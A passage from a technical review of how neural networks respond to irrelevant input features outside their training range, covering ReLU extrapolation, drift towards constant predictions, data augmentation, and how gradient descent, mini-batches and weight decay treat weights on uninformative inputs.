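Inside the training range, the slope is the same kind of sum, but over the neurons that are on for that input. In the two-neuron network both are on, so the slope is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = 0$. Far to the right only one neuron is on, and the slope is $\tfrac12$. Far to the left the slope is $-\tfrac12$, so the output rises in that direction too. Training can make the in-range sum zero without making the sums on the far left and far right zero.

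Any remaining slope in the network's output with respect to the irrelevant feature causes an error proportional to the shift. A slope of 0.01 is hard to notice when the feature moves by 1, but it changes the output by 10 when the feature moves by 1,000.

Every ReLU network with finitely many neurons becomes linear eventually. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied how soon this happens. They considered inputs $t v$ that move away from the origin in a fixed direction $v$ as $t$ grows, and proved that

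$$\left|\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big)-f(tv)}{h}-\beta_v\right| = O\!\left(\frac1t\right)$$

for any step $h>0$, where $\beta_v$ is a constant slope for that direction. The difference between the actual slope and its final value thus shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of $1/t$. The proof applies to networks with one hidden layer and squared loss in the "neural tangent kernel" regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and training takes infinitely small steps.

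Experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks behave in much the same way. They trained networks to compute four simple nonlinear functions, such as a sum of squares, with over 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each combination, they picked 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to the network's outputs along each one, from the edge of the training data outward for about ten times the data's range. The line explained more than 99% of the variation in over 96% of cases. For most of these networks, the outputs followed a straight line almost as soon as the inputs left the training range, even though the functions learned inside it were curved.

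A range-shift test starts from an ordinary input and moves parallel to one axis, so it does not quite follow the paths in this theorem. The curve still ends in a straight line for a finite network with one hidden layer, as the sums above show, and for deeper ReLU networks, which also consist of finitely many linear pieces.

### Features that were fixed or one-sided in training

Linear extrapolation gives the right answer if the correct function is linear and the network has learned its slope in every direction. Xu and colleagues tested when this happens by training networks on linear functions of up to 32 inputs, with randomly chosen coefficients. In one version, the training data covered all directions around the origin. In another, they held the first input at 0.1 during training and let it vary in the test. In other versions, they restricted some inputs to positive or negative values during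 training.

Networks extrapolated well when their training data covered all directions, and their errors stayed small even when test inputs were several times larger than any in training. They often failed to extrapolate well when an input was fixed or one-sided during training.

The fixed-input experiment is limited evidence about irrelevant features because the fixed input had a random coefficient. Like the frozen bit in Abbe and colleagues' experiments, the input was constant but still affected the target. The correct coefficient for an irrelevant constant feature is zero, but the training data do not determine that coefficient either.

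The one-sided experiments are more surprising because every input varied, so ordinary linear regression would have recovered all the coefficients exactly. A ReLU network can fit the same data and still be wrong on the other side of zero, because its slope there can be different. Training only on positive values of an input doesn't correct neurons that are active only when that input is negative.

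Xu and colleagues also proved that, in the same idealised regime as before, a network trained on a linear function approaches the correct function everywhere as the amount of data grows, provided the training distribution contains a connected region that includes points in every direction from the origin. A cube centred on the origin is one such region. An irrelevant feature has a coefficient of zero in the linear function, so with enough data the network's output nearly stops depending on it, even outside the training range. The condition always fails if a feature is constant in the training data.

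Normalising the inputs can help here. Features such as pixel brightness, age and counts are never negative, so their values all lie on one side of zero. Subtracting each feature's training average centres the data at zero, so an uninformative feature that varies takes both positive and negative values. This doesn't help with a constant feature, which becomes zero in every training example.

The usual next step, dividing by the feature's standard deviation, can make the problem worse for a constant feature, whose standard deviation is also zero. If a program divides by a small number such as 0.001 to avoid dividing by zero, a shift of 1 in the original feature becomes a shift of 1,000 in the network's input.

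In one experiment, Xu and colleagues did use truly irrelevant features. Networks had to find the largest number of connections at any point of a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each point also carried three irrelevant random numbers, between $-5$ and $5$ in training. Networks that processed the graph's structure directly and took a maximum over its points still did well when these numbers ranged from $-10$ to $10$, provided the training graphs were varied enough. Networks that took a sum instead did poorly on larger graphs. The result is encouraging but limited, because the range only doubled and both ranges were centred on zero. Taking a maximum also suited the task, since the correct answer is itself a maximum.

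### Other activation functions

Many current networks use smooth activation functions in place of ReLU. GELU, which is common in the transformer networks behind language models, approaches zero for large negative inputs and a straight line for large positive ones. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) found that the output of a GELU network usually grows without limit as the feature moves far in either direction, even though GELU itself levels off on one side.

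Networks with one hidden layer were trained to compute $x^2$ for $x$ between $-3$ and $3$. In a network with 64 neurons, 34 had a positive weight on $x$ and 30 had a negative one, so some neurons' outputs grew in each direction. The slope of the network's output was eventually $5.50$ on the right and $-5.93$ on the left. At $x=200$ and $x=-200$ the output was about 1,100 and 1,180, but the correct answer is 40,000. Of 15 networks of different widths, 14 diverged on both sides. In the other, every weight on $x$ was positive, so the output levelled off on the left.

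This feature was also a core feature, and fitting a symmetric curve like $x^2$ tends to produce weights of both signs. But random starting weights usually have both signs too, so the same thing can happen with an irrelevant feature whose weights have barely changed during training.

Saturating activation functions, which level off in both directions, give a different result. The sigmoid function always lies between 0 and 1, so no shift can change a neuron's activation by more than 1, and the output of a network with one hidden layer cannot change by more than $\sum_i |a_i|$. Rocha and colleagues' sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the correct value at the edge of the training range was 9. Saturation therefore limits the error but does not remove it. It can also cause errors, because a neuron that an irrelevant feature has pushed to its limit stops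 responding to core features.

Rescaling every input to the same length has a similar effect. As one feature grows, the rescaling shrinks all the others towards zero, until the network receives effectively the same input for every photograph. The output stays bounded, but it no longer depends on which animal is in the picture.

### Drift towards a constant prediction

Experiments with large image and text networks often show something quite different from a growing error. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to move towards a single constant value. That value is often close to the best guess that a network could make without looking at the input,

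$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(f,y_i).$$

With squared loss, this is the average training label. For a classifier trained in the usual way, it is the share of each class in the training data.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, using convolutional networks, transformers and three loss functions. The changed inputs included rotated and blurred images, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews by new authors. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the network's predictions generally were to the constant guess.

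Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the network's internal activations. A trained layer responds strongly to the activation patterns that training inputs produce, and unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well. The signal therefore weakens from layer to layer, until the constants that each layer adds determine most of the output. When they replaced the signal entering a late layer with zeros, the output was close to the best constant guess.

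Not every altered input moved predictions towards the constant guess. Handwritten digits that the researchers had altered to fool the network produced stronger activations than normal, and predictions further from the constant guess. In a network that estimated age from photographs of faces, blurring the images moved estimates towards the constant guess, but adding speckled noise raised them. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, a change that resembles something the network uses can have the opposite effect to one that is merely unfamiliar.

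Rocha and colleagues argue that these results and the growing errors occur in different settings. Softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, normalisation layers limit the size of activations, and the network's output for distant high-dimensional inputs may depend on little besides its constants. They therefore restrict their claim to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation.

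The evidence supports only part of this explanation. Kang and colleagues found the drift with squared loss as well as with softmax classifiers. They also found similar activation trends in networks with and without normalisation layers on two image datasets. Softmax and normalisation therefore do not seem necessary for the drift.

The kind of shift probably matters more. A ReLU network without added constants satisfies $f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x)$ for any positive $\alpha$, so if every input doubles, the output doubles too. Rotating a digit points the input vector in a new direction, which the network's weights may match poorly, but barely changes its length because the total brightness stays about the same. A range-shift test keeps increasing the length. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis covers ReLU networks with inputs of limited length, so it does not rule out linear growth for longer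 inputs. An image network could drift towards the constant guess when someone repaints a border in an ordinary colour, and still give extreme scores if the border's pixel values were a thousand times too large.

For this reason, the far end of a range-shift curve can be misleading by itself. Suppose half of the training photographs show cats, and the predicted probability of "cat" for one photograph falls from 0.98 to 0.5 as the border changes, then stays at 0.5. The final slope is zero, but the prediction has changed by 0.48 and the network can no longer tell the animals apart. Measuring the change from the original output, as $R_j(v)$ does, reveals the problem, and so does changing the animal while keeping the border at its new value.

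### Invariance learned from augmented data

Engineers often try to make a network ignore a property by varying it in the training data, a technique called data augmentation. They might add shifted, resized or rotated copies of each training image with the same label. This makes the property uninformative, so training encourages the network to ignore it within the range of the added copies. Several studies have examined whether the network still ignores the property when the images themselves differ from those in training.

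Most of the evidence suggests that networks don't reliably ignore irrelevant features. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested well-known image networks whose training had included random crops, so that objects appeared at many positions and sizes. They shrank 1,000 photographs, placed each on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The one-pixel shift changed some networks' predicted class up to 30% of the time.

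The flip rate depended on how familiar the images were. When the photographs were close to the networks' usual input size, about 220 pixels across, a one-pixel change altered roughly 10% of predictions. At about 100 pixels across, it altered roughly 30% in the more modern networks. To check that the black background did not cause the effect, Azulay and Weiss also used ordinary crops and measured how typical each image was by comparing it with its ten most similar training images. The flip rate was close to zero for the most typical images and approached 30% for the least typical.

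Azulay and Weiss then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of augmentation. One network was trained on shrunken images at random positions, and another on enlarged and cropped ones. Each became less sensitive to one-pixel shifts mainly for images like those in its own augmented data. They found no sign that either network had learned a general rule about position.

A network can also get this kind of invariance from its design. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position, but most also subsample, keeping only some positions, such as every second one. A one-pixel shift can then move a detected pattern from a position the network keeps to one it discards. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without subsampling whose predictions never changed under such shifts, even for image sizes not used in training. It was about as accurate as a similar network with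 subsampling, but the method requires too much computation for large images.

Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, trained networks on handwritten digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees and measured how much the outputs varied across the four rotations of each image. As training went on, the variance fell for new digits but rose for pictures of clothing rotated by the same angles. The networks had learned to ignore the rotation of digits but not rotation in general.

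Part of this rise may have a simpler cause. An untrained network's outputs tend to be similar for all inputs, so they also vary little when the input is rotated. As the network learns to respond to shapes, its outputs for clothing may vary more with any change to the input, including rotation. Dividing the variance across rotations by the variance across different pictures would help separate the two explanations.

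Lyle and colleagues also proved that the failure depends on the type of model. Training a linear model with a strictly convex loss (one with a single lowest point) on all the rotations makes it invariant for every possible input, but neural networks have no such guarantee.

Kvinge and colleagues were somewhat more positive. In their experiments on rotation, invariance learned from augmentation carried over mildly to images with common kinds of corruption. They were more cautious about images from a completely different domain, where a network may look invariant only because it is insensitive to its input. One of their measures corrects for this by dividing the effect of a rotation by the typical distance between the network's representations of different images, so that a network doesn't score as invariant to rotation merely because it responds weakly to everything.

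These findings are compatible, since lightly corrupted photographs resemble the training data more than clothing resembles digits. They also show a limit of the basic range-shift test, which keeps the other features at ordinary values. A network may ignore a shift or rotation in familiar images but respond to the same change in unfamiliar ones. If users are likely to supply images of a new size or type, a tester should repeat the sweep on those images too.

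### Interpreting a failed test

A network fails a range-shift test if its output changes when the irrelevant feature moves outside its training range. Failure shows that the output depends on the feature somewhere, but the network may still ignore the feature on inputs within that range.

Suppose a network computes $f(x,z) = x + 3z$ and was trained on data in which $z$ is always zero. Its predictions are correct whenever $z=0$, and deleting the weight on $z$ would not change them. At $z=1$, the output is wrong by 3. The two-neuron network is similar, except that its irrelevant feature varied in training. In both cases $z$ did not improve the network's predictions, but the network would give wrong answers if $z$ changed enough after deployment.

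If a feature varied in training, also testing it within its training range helps distinguish these cases. If the output changes when the feature moves between two familiar values, the network relies on it for ordinary inputs. If only out-of-range values have an effect, the problem is how the network extrapolates. This comparison is impossible for a feature that was constant in training, because it has only one familiar value. The output's slope with respect to that feature might be left over from the random starting weights, or training might have changed it by accident. Comparing the trained network with its starting weights is more informative than looking at the slope alone.

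How much a failure matters depends on whether the new values can occur. Hooker and Mentch's objection to unrealistic inputs applies even more strongly here, because every point in the outer part of the sweep is unlike the training data. A network's response to a border fifty times brighter than white is of little practical interest if no camera or file can produce one. Its response to a red border matters more, because anyone could upload a photograph with one.

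## What gradient descent does to the weights on uninformative inputs

Gradient descent removes some of a network's random starting weights on irrelevant inputs, leaves others unchanged and makes a few larger. What happens to a weight depends mostly on how its input varied in the training data, as a linear model with one irrelevant input shows.

### A linear model with one irrelevant input

Let the model be

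$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b,$$

where $x_1$ is relevant and averages zero, $x_2$ is irrelevant, and $b$ is the bias, a constant that the model adds to every output. The weight $w_2$ starts at 0.3 and the bias at 0. With a loss of half the average squared error, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ is

$$w_2 \leftarrow w_2 - \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)\,x_2\big].$$

Suppose $x_2$ is 0 in every training example. The average is then zero, so $w_2$ stays at 0.3 however long training lasts, and setting $x_2$ to 10 afterwards changes the output by 3. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) derives that, in linear regression with any number of always-zero inputs, the trained model's response to those inputs depends only on their starting weights.

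If $x_2$ is always 1 and the target is $2x_1+1$, training more than doubles the model's reliance on $x_2$, although $x_2$ carries no information. The model needs an intercept of 1, which $w_2$ and $b$ can supply together. Both receive the same gradient, so both rise by 0.35, $w_2$ to 0.65 and $b$ to 0.35.

Light weight decay on both $w_2$ and $b$ does not drive $w_2$ to zero. It favours the smallest value of $w_2^2+b^2$, which for a fixed sum occurs when the two are equal, so each ends at about 0.5. If weight decay applies to $w_2$ but not to the bias, as in some training set-ups, the bias ends up supplying the whole intercept and $w_2$ goes to zero.

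Whether a constant feature is coded as 0 or 1 often depends only on the file format. Subtracting each feature's training average, as described earlier, makes every constant feature always zero. This prevents its weight from growing but doesn't remove the weight's starting value.

Finally, let $x_2$ vary independently of $x_1$ and the target, with mean zero and variance $v$. The average in the update becomes $v\,w_2$, so each step multiplies the weight by a fixed factor:

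$$w_2 \leftarrow (1-\eta v)\,w_2.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $v = 1$, fifty steps reduce the weight from 0.3 to about 0.0015. With $v = 0.01$, fifty steps reduce it only to about 0.285, and merely halving it takes nearly 700 steps. He and colleagues prove that the time needed is proportional to $1/v$ in deep linear networks too, once the weights are close to their final values. An input that barely varies can therefore behave like a constant one for a whole training run. Dividing each input by its standard deviation avoids the delay. (In a finite dataset the weight settles at a small chance value instead of exactly zero.)

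### Constant inputs in networks with several layers

In a network with several layers, the gradient for a first-layer weight is still a product of the input and a signal from the later layers. If the input is always zero, so is the gradient. He et al. show that the weights on such inputs never change in ReLU networks trained with either full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, or mini-batch gradient descent.

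The network's reliance on the input can still change because training updates the later layers. Take the network $f = q\,(p\,x_1 + u\,x_2)$ with target $2x_1$ and $x_2$ always zero. Let $p$ and $q$ start at 0.5 and $u$ at 0.3, so raising $x_2$ by 1 initially raises the output by $qu = 0.15$. To fit the target, training has to raise $pq$ from 0.25 to 2. With small steps, $p$ and $q$ rise together to about 1.41. $u$ is still 0.3, but raising $x_2$ by 1 now raises the output by 0.42.

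If $p$ and $q$ had started at 2, the effect of $x_2$ would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.42. He and colleagues prove a version of this for deep linear networks. Under certain conditions on the starting weights, reliance on an always-zero input grows if the response to the relevant inputs starts too small, and shrinks if that response starts too large.

They also looked for frozen weights in a network that classified MNIST digits with 98.14% accuracy. They chose the direction in which the training images varied least, a weighted pattern of pixels with almost no variance. Changing the first-layer weights along this direction had no effect on the output for an ordinary image of a "2". The changed and original networks gave different outputs only after the researchers also moved the image in that direction.

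One frozen weight may do little harm, but a border can contain hundreds of constant pixels. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated how the effects add up. They considered a ReLU network with $m$ neurons and $d$ inputs, in which only the first layer trains and the training data never vary along $\ell$ of the $d$ directions. With standard starting weights, the slope of the output across those unused directions is, with high probability, at least

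$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}},$$

where $k$ is the number of neurons that are on for the given input. If half the neurons are on and half the directions are unused, this is about 0.35. An image with 784 pixel values of about 1 has a length of 28, so a change a tenth as long could move the output by about 1 if the slope persisted. Melamed and colleagues also prove that when the unused directions far outnumber the neurons, a single direction of change can flip the predicted class of any input, although the size of the change needed varies.

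Smaller starting weights proportionally reduce the slope of the network's output along unused directions. Melamed and colleagues tested this on MNIST images compressed to 32 dimensions, which left 752 unused directions. Shrinking the first layer's starting weights made the trained network harder to fool with changes along the unused directions. It had almost no effect on how easily changes within the 32 dimensions fooled the network.

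### How mini-batches shrink the weights faster

The most detailed analysis of irrelevant inputs that do vary is by Beneventano and colleagues. They call the set of inputs that the target depends on its *support*, and study when training finds the support in the first layer, meaning that the first-layer weights on all other inputs go to zero.

Their main theorem concerns deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function, with squared loss. It assumes that the relevant and irrelevant inputs are uncorrelated in the training data. In suitable coordinates, one step multiplies the first-layer weight on irrelevant input $j$ by

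$$1-\eta\,a\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2] \quad\text{(full batch)},$$

$$1-\eta\,a\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]-\frac{\eta^2}{2B}\,a^2c^2 \quad\text{(mini-batches of size } B\text{, on average)}.$$

The first expression is the factor from the linear model, except that it also includes the number $a$, which measures how strongly the later layers pass on the neuron's output and is never negative. The number $c$ depends on the fourth moment of the irrelevant inputs, and therefore on how much their variance differs from batch to batch.

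The extra term arises because the irrelevant input varies more in some batches than in others. Suppose a full-batch step multiplies the input's weight by 0.9, so two steps multiply it by 0.81. If the data is split into two batches, a step on the batch where the input varies more might multiply the weight by 0.85, and a step on the other batch by 0.95. Together, these steps multiply it by 0.8075, which is slightly less than 0.81 because two unequal factors have a smaller product than two equal factors with the same average.

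The ratio of the extra term to the ordinary shrinkage grows with $\eta/B$, the step size divided by the batch size. (A proposition in the paper's appendix has the batch size squared, but its proof ends with $\eta/B$.) The effect is modest. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $a$, $c$ and $\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$ all equal to 1, the ordinary term is 0.1, and the extra term is 0.005 for batches of one example and 0.00005 for batches of 100.

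### Why shrinkage can stop, and how noise restarts it

Mini-batches matter much more once $a$ approaches zero. The later layers have then stopped passing on the neuron's output, both terms vanish, and the first-layer weight stops changing.

Suppose an irrelevant input $z$ contributes $q\,p\,z$ to the output, where the first-layer weight $p$ starts at 0.5 and the second-layer weight $q$ starts at 0.3. The loss is lowest when $pq = 0$, which requires only one of the weights to be zero. If gradient descent takes very small steps, $p^2-q^2$ keeps its starting value of 0.16, so $q$ falls to 0 and $p$ stops at 0.4. The output then no longer depends on $z$, even far outside the training range, although the first layer still has a sizeable weight on it.

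Beneventano and colleagues show that full-batch descent on longer chains also eliminates whichever weight was smallest at the start, which is equally likely to be in any layer. In diagonal networks, which consist entirely of separate chains, the first layer therefore eliminates all $m$ irrelevant inputs with probability less than $L^{-m}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. With three layers and ten irrelevant inputs, that is less than 1 in 59,000.

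Mini-batch noise can remove the leftover weight. Let $g$ be the slope of the current batch's loss with respect to the product $pq$. One step changes $p$ to $p-\eta g q$ and $q$ to $q-\eta g p$. Squaring and subtracting gives

$$p_{\text{new}}^2-q_{\text{new}}^2=(1-\eta^2g^2)\,(p^2-q^2).$$

Under full-batch descent, $g$ goes to zero as the loss reaches its minimum, so the difference stops shrinking. With mini-batches and noisy labels, $g$ remains non-zero on most batches, positive on some and negative on others, and each of these steps narrows the difference. Since the product stays close to zero, both weights have to approach zero. If $g$ alternates between 1 and $-1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, then $p$ falls from 0.4 to about 0.03 in 500 steps.

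Beneventano and colleagues divide training into two phases. In the first, the loss falls and the network stops responding to the irrelevant inputs, though often because of its later layers. This phase takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, and full-batch descent normally ends there. In the second, mini-batch descent gradually moves through sets of weights that fit the data equally well, towards those with small first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs.

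For two-layer chains, the second phase takes time proportional to $B/\eta^2$, where $B$ is the batch size and $\eta$ is the step size. The proven upper bound on this time grows doubly exponentially with depth, so it gives no practical assurance for deep networks. The second phase needs a lasting source of noise, such as random label errors or a target that the model cannot fit exactly. If the network can fit every label, $g$ goes to zero on every batch and the leftover weights remain.

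### Experiments on synthetic targets and MNIST

To test the theory, Beneventano and colleagues generated data with 15 normally distributed inputs, of which only the first five mattered. The target was either the sum of those five or the sine of that sum. They drew 5,000 examples and used each one twice, adding a small random error to the label in one copy and subtracting the same error in the other. They then trained networks from the same starting weights with different batch sizes and step sizes, and tracked the overall size of the first-layer weights on the ten irrelevant inputs.

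All the networks reached similar losses. Under full-batch descent, the irrelevant weights shrank for a while and then stopped. Under mini-batch descent, they kept shrinking towards zero at a speed roughly proportional to $\eta/B$. Full-batch descent with weight decay had the same effect. The pattern held for four random seeds. These results agree closely with the theory, but the data suited it, because the researchers had centred the irrelevant inputs and built in the kind of balanced label noise that drives the second phase.

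On MNIST, the same researchers trained ordinary fully connected networks with several batch sizes. The test losses were again comparable, but with smaller batches, maps of the pixels that mattered to each network showed the relevant part of the image more clearly.

The corner pixels are always zero, so training doesn't change their weights at any batch size, and they keep their random starting values. But images are often prepared by subtracting one average brightness from every pixel, which turns the corners into a negative constant. Training then does change their weights, which act as part of the bias, like $w_2$ in the example where $x_2$ was always 1.

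Beneventano and colleagues also trained a small three-layer network on 512 features from a pretrained image classifier, using CIFAR-10. Nobody knows which of those features are irrelevant, so they trained a reference network with strong weight decay and treated the features it dropped as irrelevant. The network trained with mini-batch descent relied mainly on a similarly small set. This shows that the two methods tend to agree, but not that the dropped features were irrelevant.

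### What weight decay adds

Weight decay acts even on a weight whose gradient is zero. For an input that is always zero, nothing else acts on the first-layer weight, so after $t$ steps

$$w^{(t)}=(1-\eta\lambda)^t\,w^{(0)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Melamed and colleagues prove this for their two-layer networks. *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks* (2026) extends it to any loss that depends only on the outputs for the training inputs. It also shows that starting with perfectly balanced layers is no substitute: the layers stay balanced, but without weight decay the weights on unused directions never shrink.

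The decay can be slow. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.001$, a weight takes about 6,900 steps to halve and about 46,000 to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. The decay rate depends only on the product $\eta\lambda$, so reducing the step size late in training, as engineers often do, slows the decay. The formula does not apply to an input with a constant nonzero value, whose weight keeps part of the intercept.

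If an irrelevant input varies, weight decay keeps its first-layer weights shrinking when they would otherwise stall. In a deep linear network, each full-batch step multiplies such a weight by $1-\eta a\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]-\eta\lambda$, so the weight continues to shrink after $a$ reaches zero. Beneventano and colleagues conclude that any amount of weight decay makes the network find the support in its first layer, with or without mini-batches.

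Weight decay also shrinks the weights of neurons that are off for every training input. Such a neuron receives no gradient from the loss, so without weight decay its weights can have any values, and it may switch on when an irrelevant feature moves outside its training range. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay Requires Both Large Overparametrization* (2025) analyses ReLU networks with very small starting weights and light weight decay. Early in training, each neuron either lines up with a single direction determined by the data or switches off for all the training examples. The weights of the switched-off neurons then decay to zero. The proof depends on special assumptions about the data.

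Experiments on small transformers suggest that the benefit of weight decay extends beyond individual weights. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studies models trained on data that several different rules fit equally well. Of 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 followed a rule based on the first symbol of the input when tested on unfamiliar data, where their accuracy was about 55%. With weight decay, every one-layer model followed a rule based on counting symbols instead. The paper attributes this to weight decay pruning leftover parts of the network that don't affect accuracy on familiar inputs.

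### The balance condition for ReLU networks

ReLU networks are harder to analyse than linear networks because each neuron learns only from the examples that activate it, rather than from every example. Beneventano and colleagues split the update to a ReLU neuron's weight on an irrelevant input into two parts. One part always shrinks the weight or leaves it unchanged. The other is a sum over examples of the irrelevant input multiplied by the network's current error on the relevant part of the task.

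In a linear network, the second part averages to zero over the whole dataset. In a ReLU network, the sum covers only some of the examples, and within those the irrelevant input may happen to correlate with the error. The input must therefore be unrelated to the target at every value of the relevant inputs, not just on average. Otherwise, some of the weights can grow.

The second part shrinks with the network's errors. Once the network computes the correct answer from the relevant inputs alone, the next gradient step cannot increase the weights on the irrelevant inputs. But that step may change the later layers, or which neurons are active, and so create new errors. This is why Beneventano and colleagues could not prove that the irrelevant weights reach zero. In their ReLU experiments, these weights shrank as in a linear network for some neurons but not for others.

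The proofs are narrower than the paper's title suggests. The shrinkage factors apply to linear networks, and the second-phase results apply only to linear networks made of separate chains. The claim that weight decay finds the support is meant to cover ReLU networks too, but the proof for them deals only with inputs that are always zero. For inputs that vary, the evidence in ordinary ReLU networks is experimental.

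### Later work on finding the relevant inputs

A network's reliance on irrelevant inputs depends both on their weights and on how quickly it finds the relevant inputs. Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, studied images made up of a few patterns that determined the label and background patterns that appeared independently. They proved that a two-layer network first finds a rough version of the relevant patterns, then refines them, and only then learns an accurate classifier.

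The proof requires each relevant pattern to be correlated with the label by itself, which gives gradient descent a signal from the start. If each pattern instead appears independently half the time, the label can depend on a combination of patterns, such as whether an odd number of them are present, while no single pattern predicts it. Shi and colleagues show that in this case a broad class of efficient methods, including mini-batch gradient descent, fails to do even slightly better than guessing.

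*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) gives a more exact timetable for shallow networks. A neuron's alignment with a relevant direction barely changes for a long time, roughly proportional to the number of inputs, and then rises to nearly its full value in a much shorter time. The paper also proves limits on how much the neuron's other coordinates grow meanwhile. A network saved before the rise in alignment may therefore still depend mainly on its random starting weights, even if it would come to rely on the relevant inputs with more training.

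In some recent experiments, first layers did concentrate on few inputs or directions. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) trained a ReLU network by adding neurons in stages, on a task where some input bits indicate which of 16 other bits determine the answer. In the final network, each first-layer neuron had large weights on only a few neighbouring bits of the 16. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that training with added noise aligns the neurons' weights along a limited number of directions. In its experiments, the remaining weights often gathered near zero and had a negligible effect. But a direction can combine relevant and irrelevant inputs, so a network with few directions may still use the irrelevant ones.

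In *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Demir and Doğan (2026) studied two-layer networks trained on one example at a time, with each example seen only once and no weight decay on the first layer. The target depended on only a few directions in the input, and all the other directions were noise. In simulations with ReLU networks, the first-layer weights on the irrelevant directions grew during training.

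The weights also became coordinated. In a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, Demir and Doğan measured the largest shared pattern in the neurons' responses to irrelevant inputs. Its size was about 63, compared with at most about 4 for random starting weights. It accounted for only 5.5% of the neurons' total response to irrelevant inputs, but it was 40% as large as their response to the relevant direction. A shared response is more harmful than many independent ones because it doesn't average out when the output layer adds the neurons' outputs together.

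This is compatible with the finding that small batches shrink irrelevant weights, because noise can either shrink weights or push them away from zero. In the linear model at the start of this section, if the labels contain random errors of variance $s^2$ and each step uses a single example, every step gives $w_2$ a random push. The pushes and the shrinkage balance when the average of $w_2^2$ is about $\eta s^2/2$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $s=1$, the typical size of $w_2$ is about 0.22, not far below its starting value of 0.3.

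In the two-weight chain, by contrast, the push on $p$ is proportional to $q$, so it disappears as both weights approach zero. In an ordinary network, a neuron that responds to an irrelevant input usually responds to relevant ones too. Reducing its outgoing weight to zero would also remove the relevant signal, so the weight stays nonzero and the random pushes continue. The two studies probably disagree because of this difference and because Demir and Doğan train only briefly, for a number of steps that is a fixed multiple of the number of inputs.

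Demir and Doğan also compared ordinary training with a version that fixed the directions of the irrelevant weights at the start. In a ReLU network with 300 inputs and 300 neurons, fixing them lowered the test error, even though both versions learned the relevant direction at a similar rate. It also stopped the irrelevant weights from growing, so the comparison cannot show whether their size or their coordination raised the error in ordinary training. Fixing the directions requires knowing which ones are irrelevant. The mathematical results cover smooth activation functions but not ReLU. Even so, the simulations show that small batches alone are not a dependable way to remove weights on irrelevant inputs.

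## Why ReLU networks can learn features unrelated to the label

In linear networks, gradient descent tends to shrink the weights on uninformative inputs. But in *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer ReLU network can build up weights on features that are independent of the label, even when other features determine the label perfectly. This effect, which they call feature contamination, is present in the gradient averaged over all the data, so mini-batch noise does not cause it.

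### The data model

The task has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, which are equally common. Each input is a sum of fixed patterns $m_j$, and each pattern has a random strength $z_j$:

$$x = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{core}} y\,z_j\,m_j \;+ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{background}} z_j\,m_j.$$

In training, every strength lies between 0 and 1 and is independent of the label and of the other strengths. The label sets the sign of the core patterns, so they point in opposite directions in the two classes. Background patterns have the same sign in both classes, so they are uninformative features. At test time, the core strengths keep their distribution, but the background strengths lie between $-1$ and $0$. This amounts to a range-shift test on all the background features at once.

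Zhang and colleagues chose the model to rule out other explanations for failure. The background features don't predict the label, so they are not spurious. The core features are enough to predict the label perfectly. All the patterns are at right angles to each other, so a simple linear operation could remove the background and leave the core features intact.

The network has $m$ neurons and no biases:

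$$h(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} a_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k\cdot x).$$

Each output weight $a_k$ is randomly set to $1/m$ or $-1/m$ and stays fixed, so only the first layer trains. The network predicts class $+1$ when the score $h(x)$ is positive. Training uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,h(x))$, which is zero when the score has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1.

### How the background weights grow

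Gradient descent changes a neuron's weight on background pattern $j$ in proportion to

$$a_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\;\mathbf{1}_{h(x)\le 1}\;\mathbf{1}_{w_k\cdot x\,\ge\,0}\;z_j\,\big].$$

Each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the average covers only examples that have nonzero loss and activate the neuron. For a core pattern, $y\,z_j$ replaces $z_j$, and the two factors of $y$ multiply to 1. Both classes therefore push a core weight in the same direction. They push a background weight in opposite directions, and these pushes cancel if the neuron responds equally to both classes.

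Training upsets this balance in four steps:

1. The random starting weights make some neurons respond slightly more to the class that their output weight favours. Growing core weights strengthen this preference, until each of these neurons is on for almost every example of one class and off for almost every example of the other.
2. The average for a background weight then covers only one class, so nothing cancels the push from that class.
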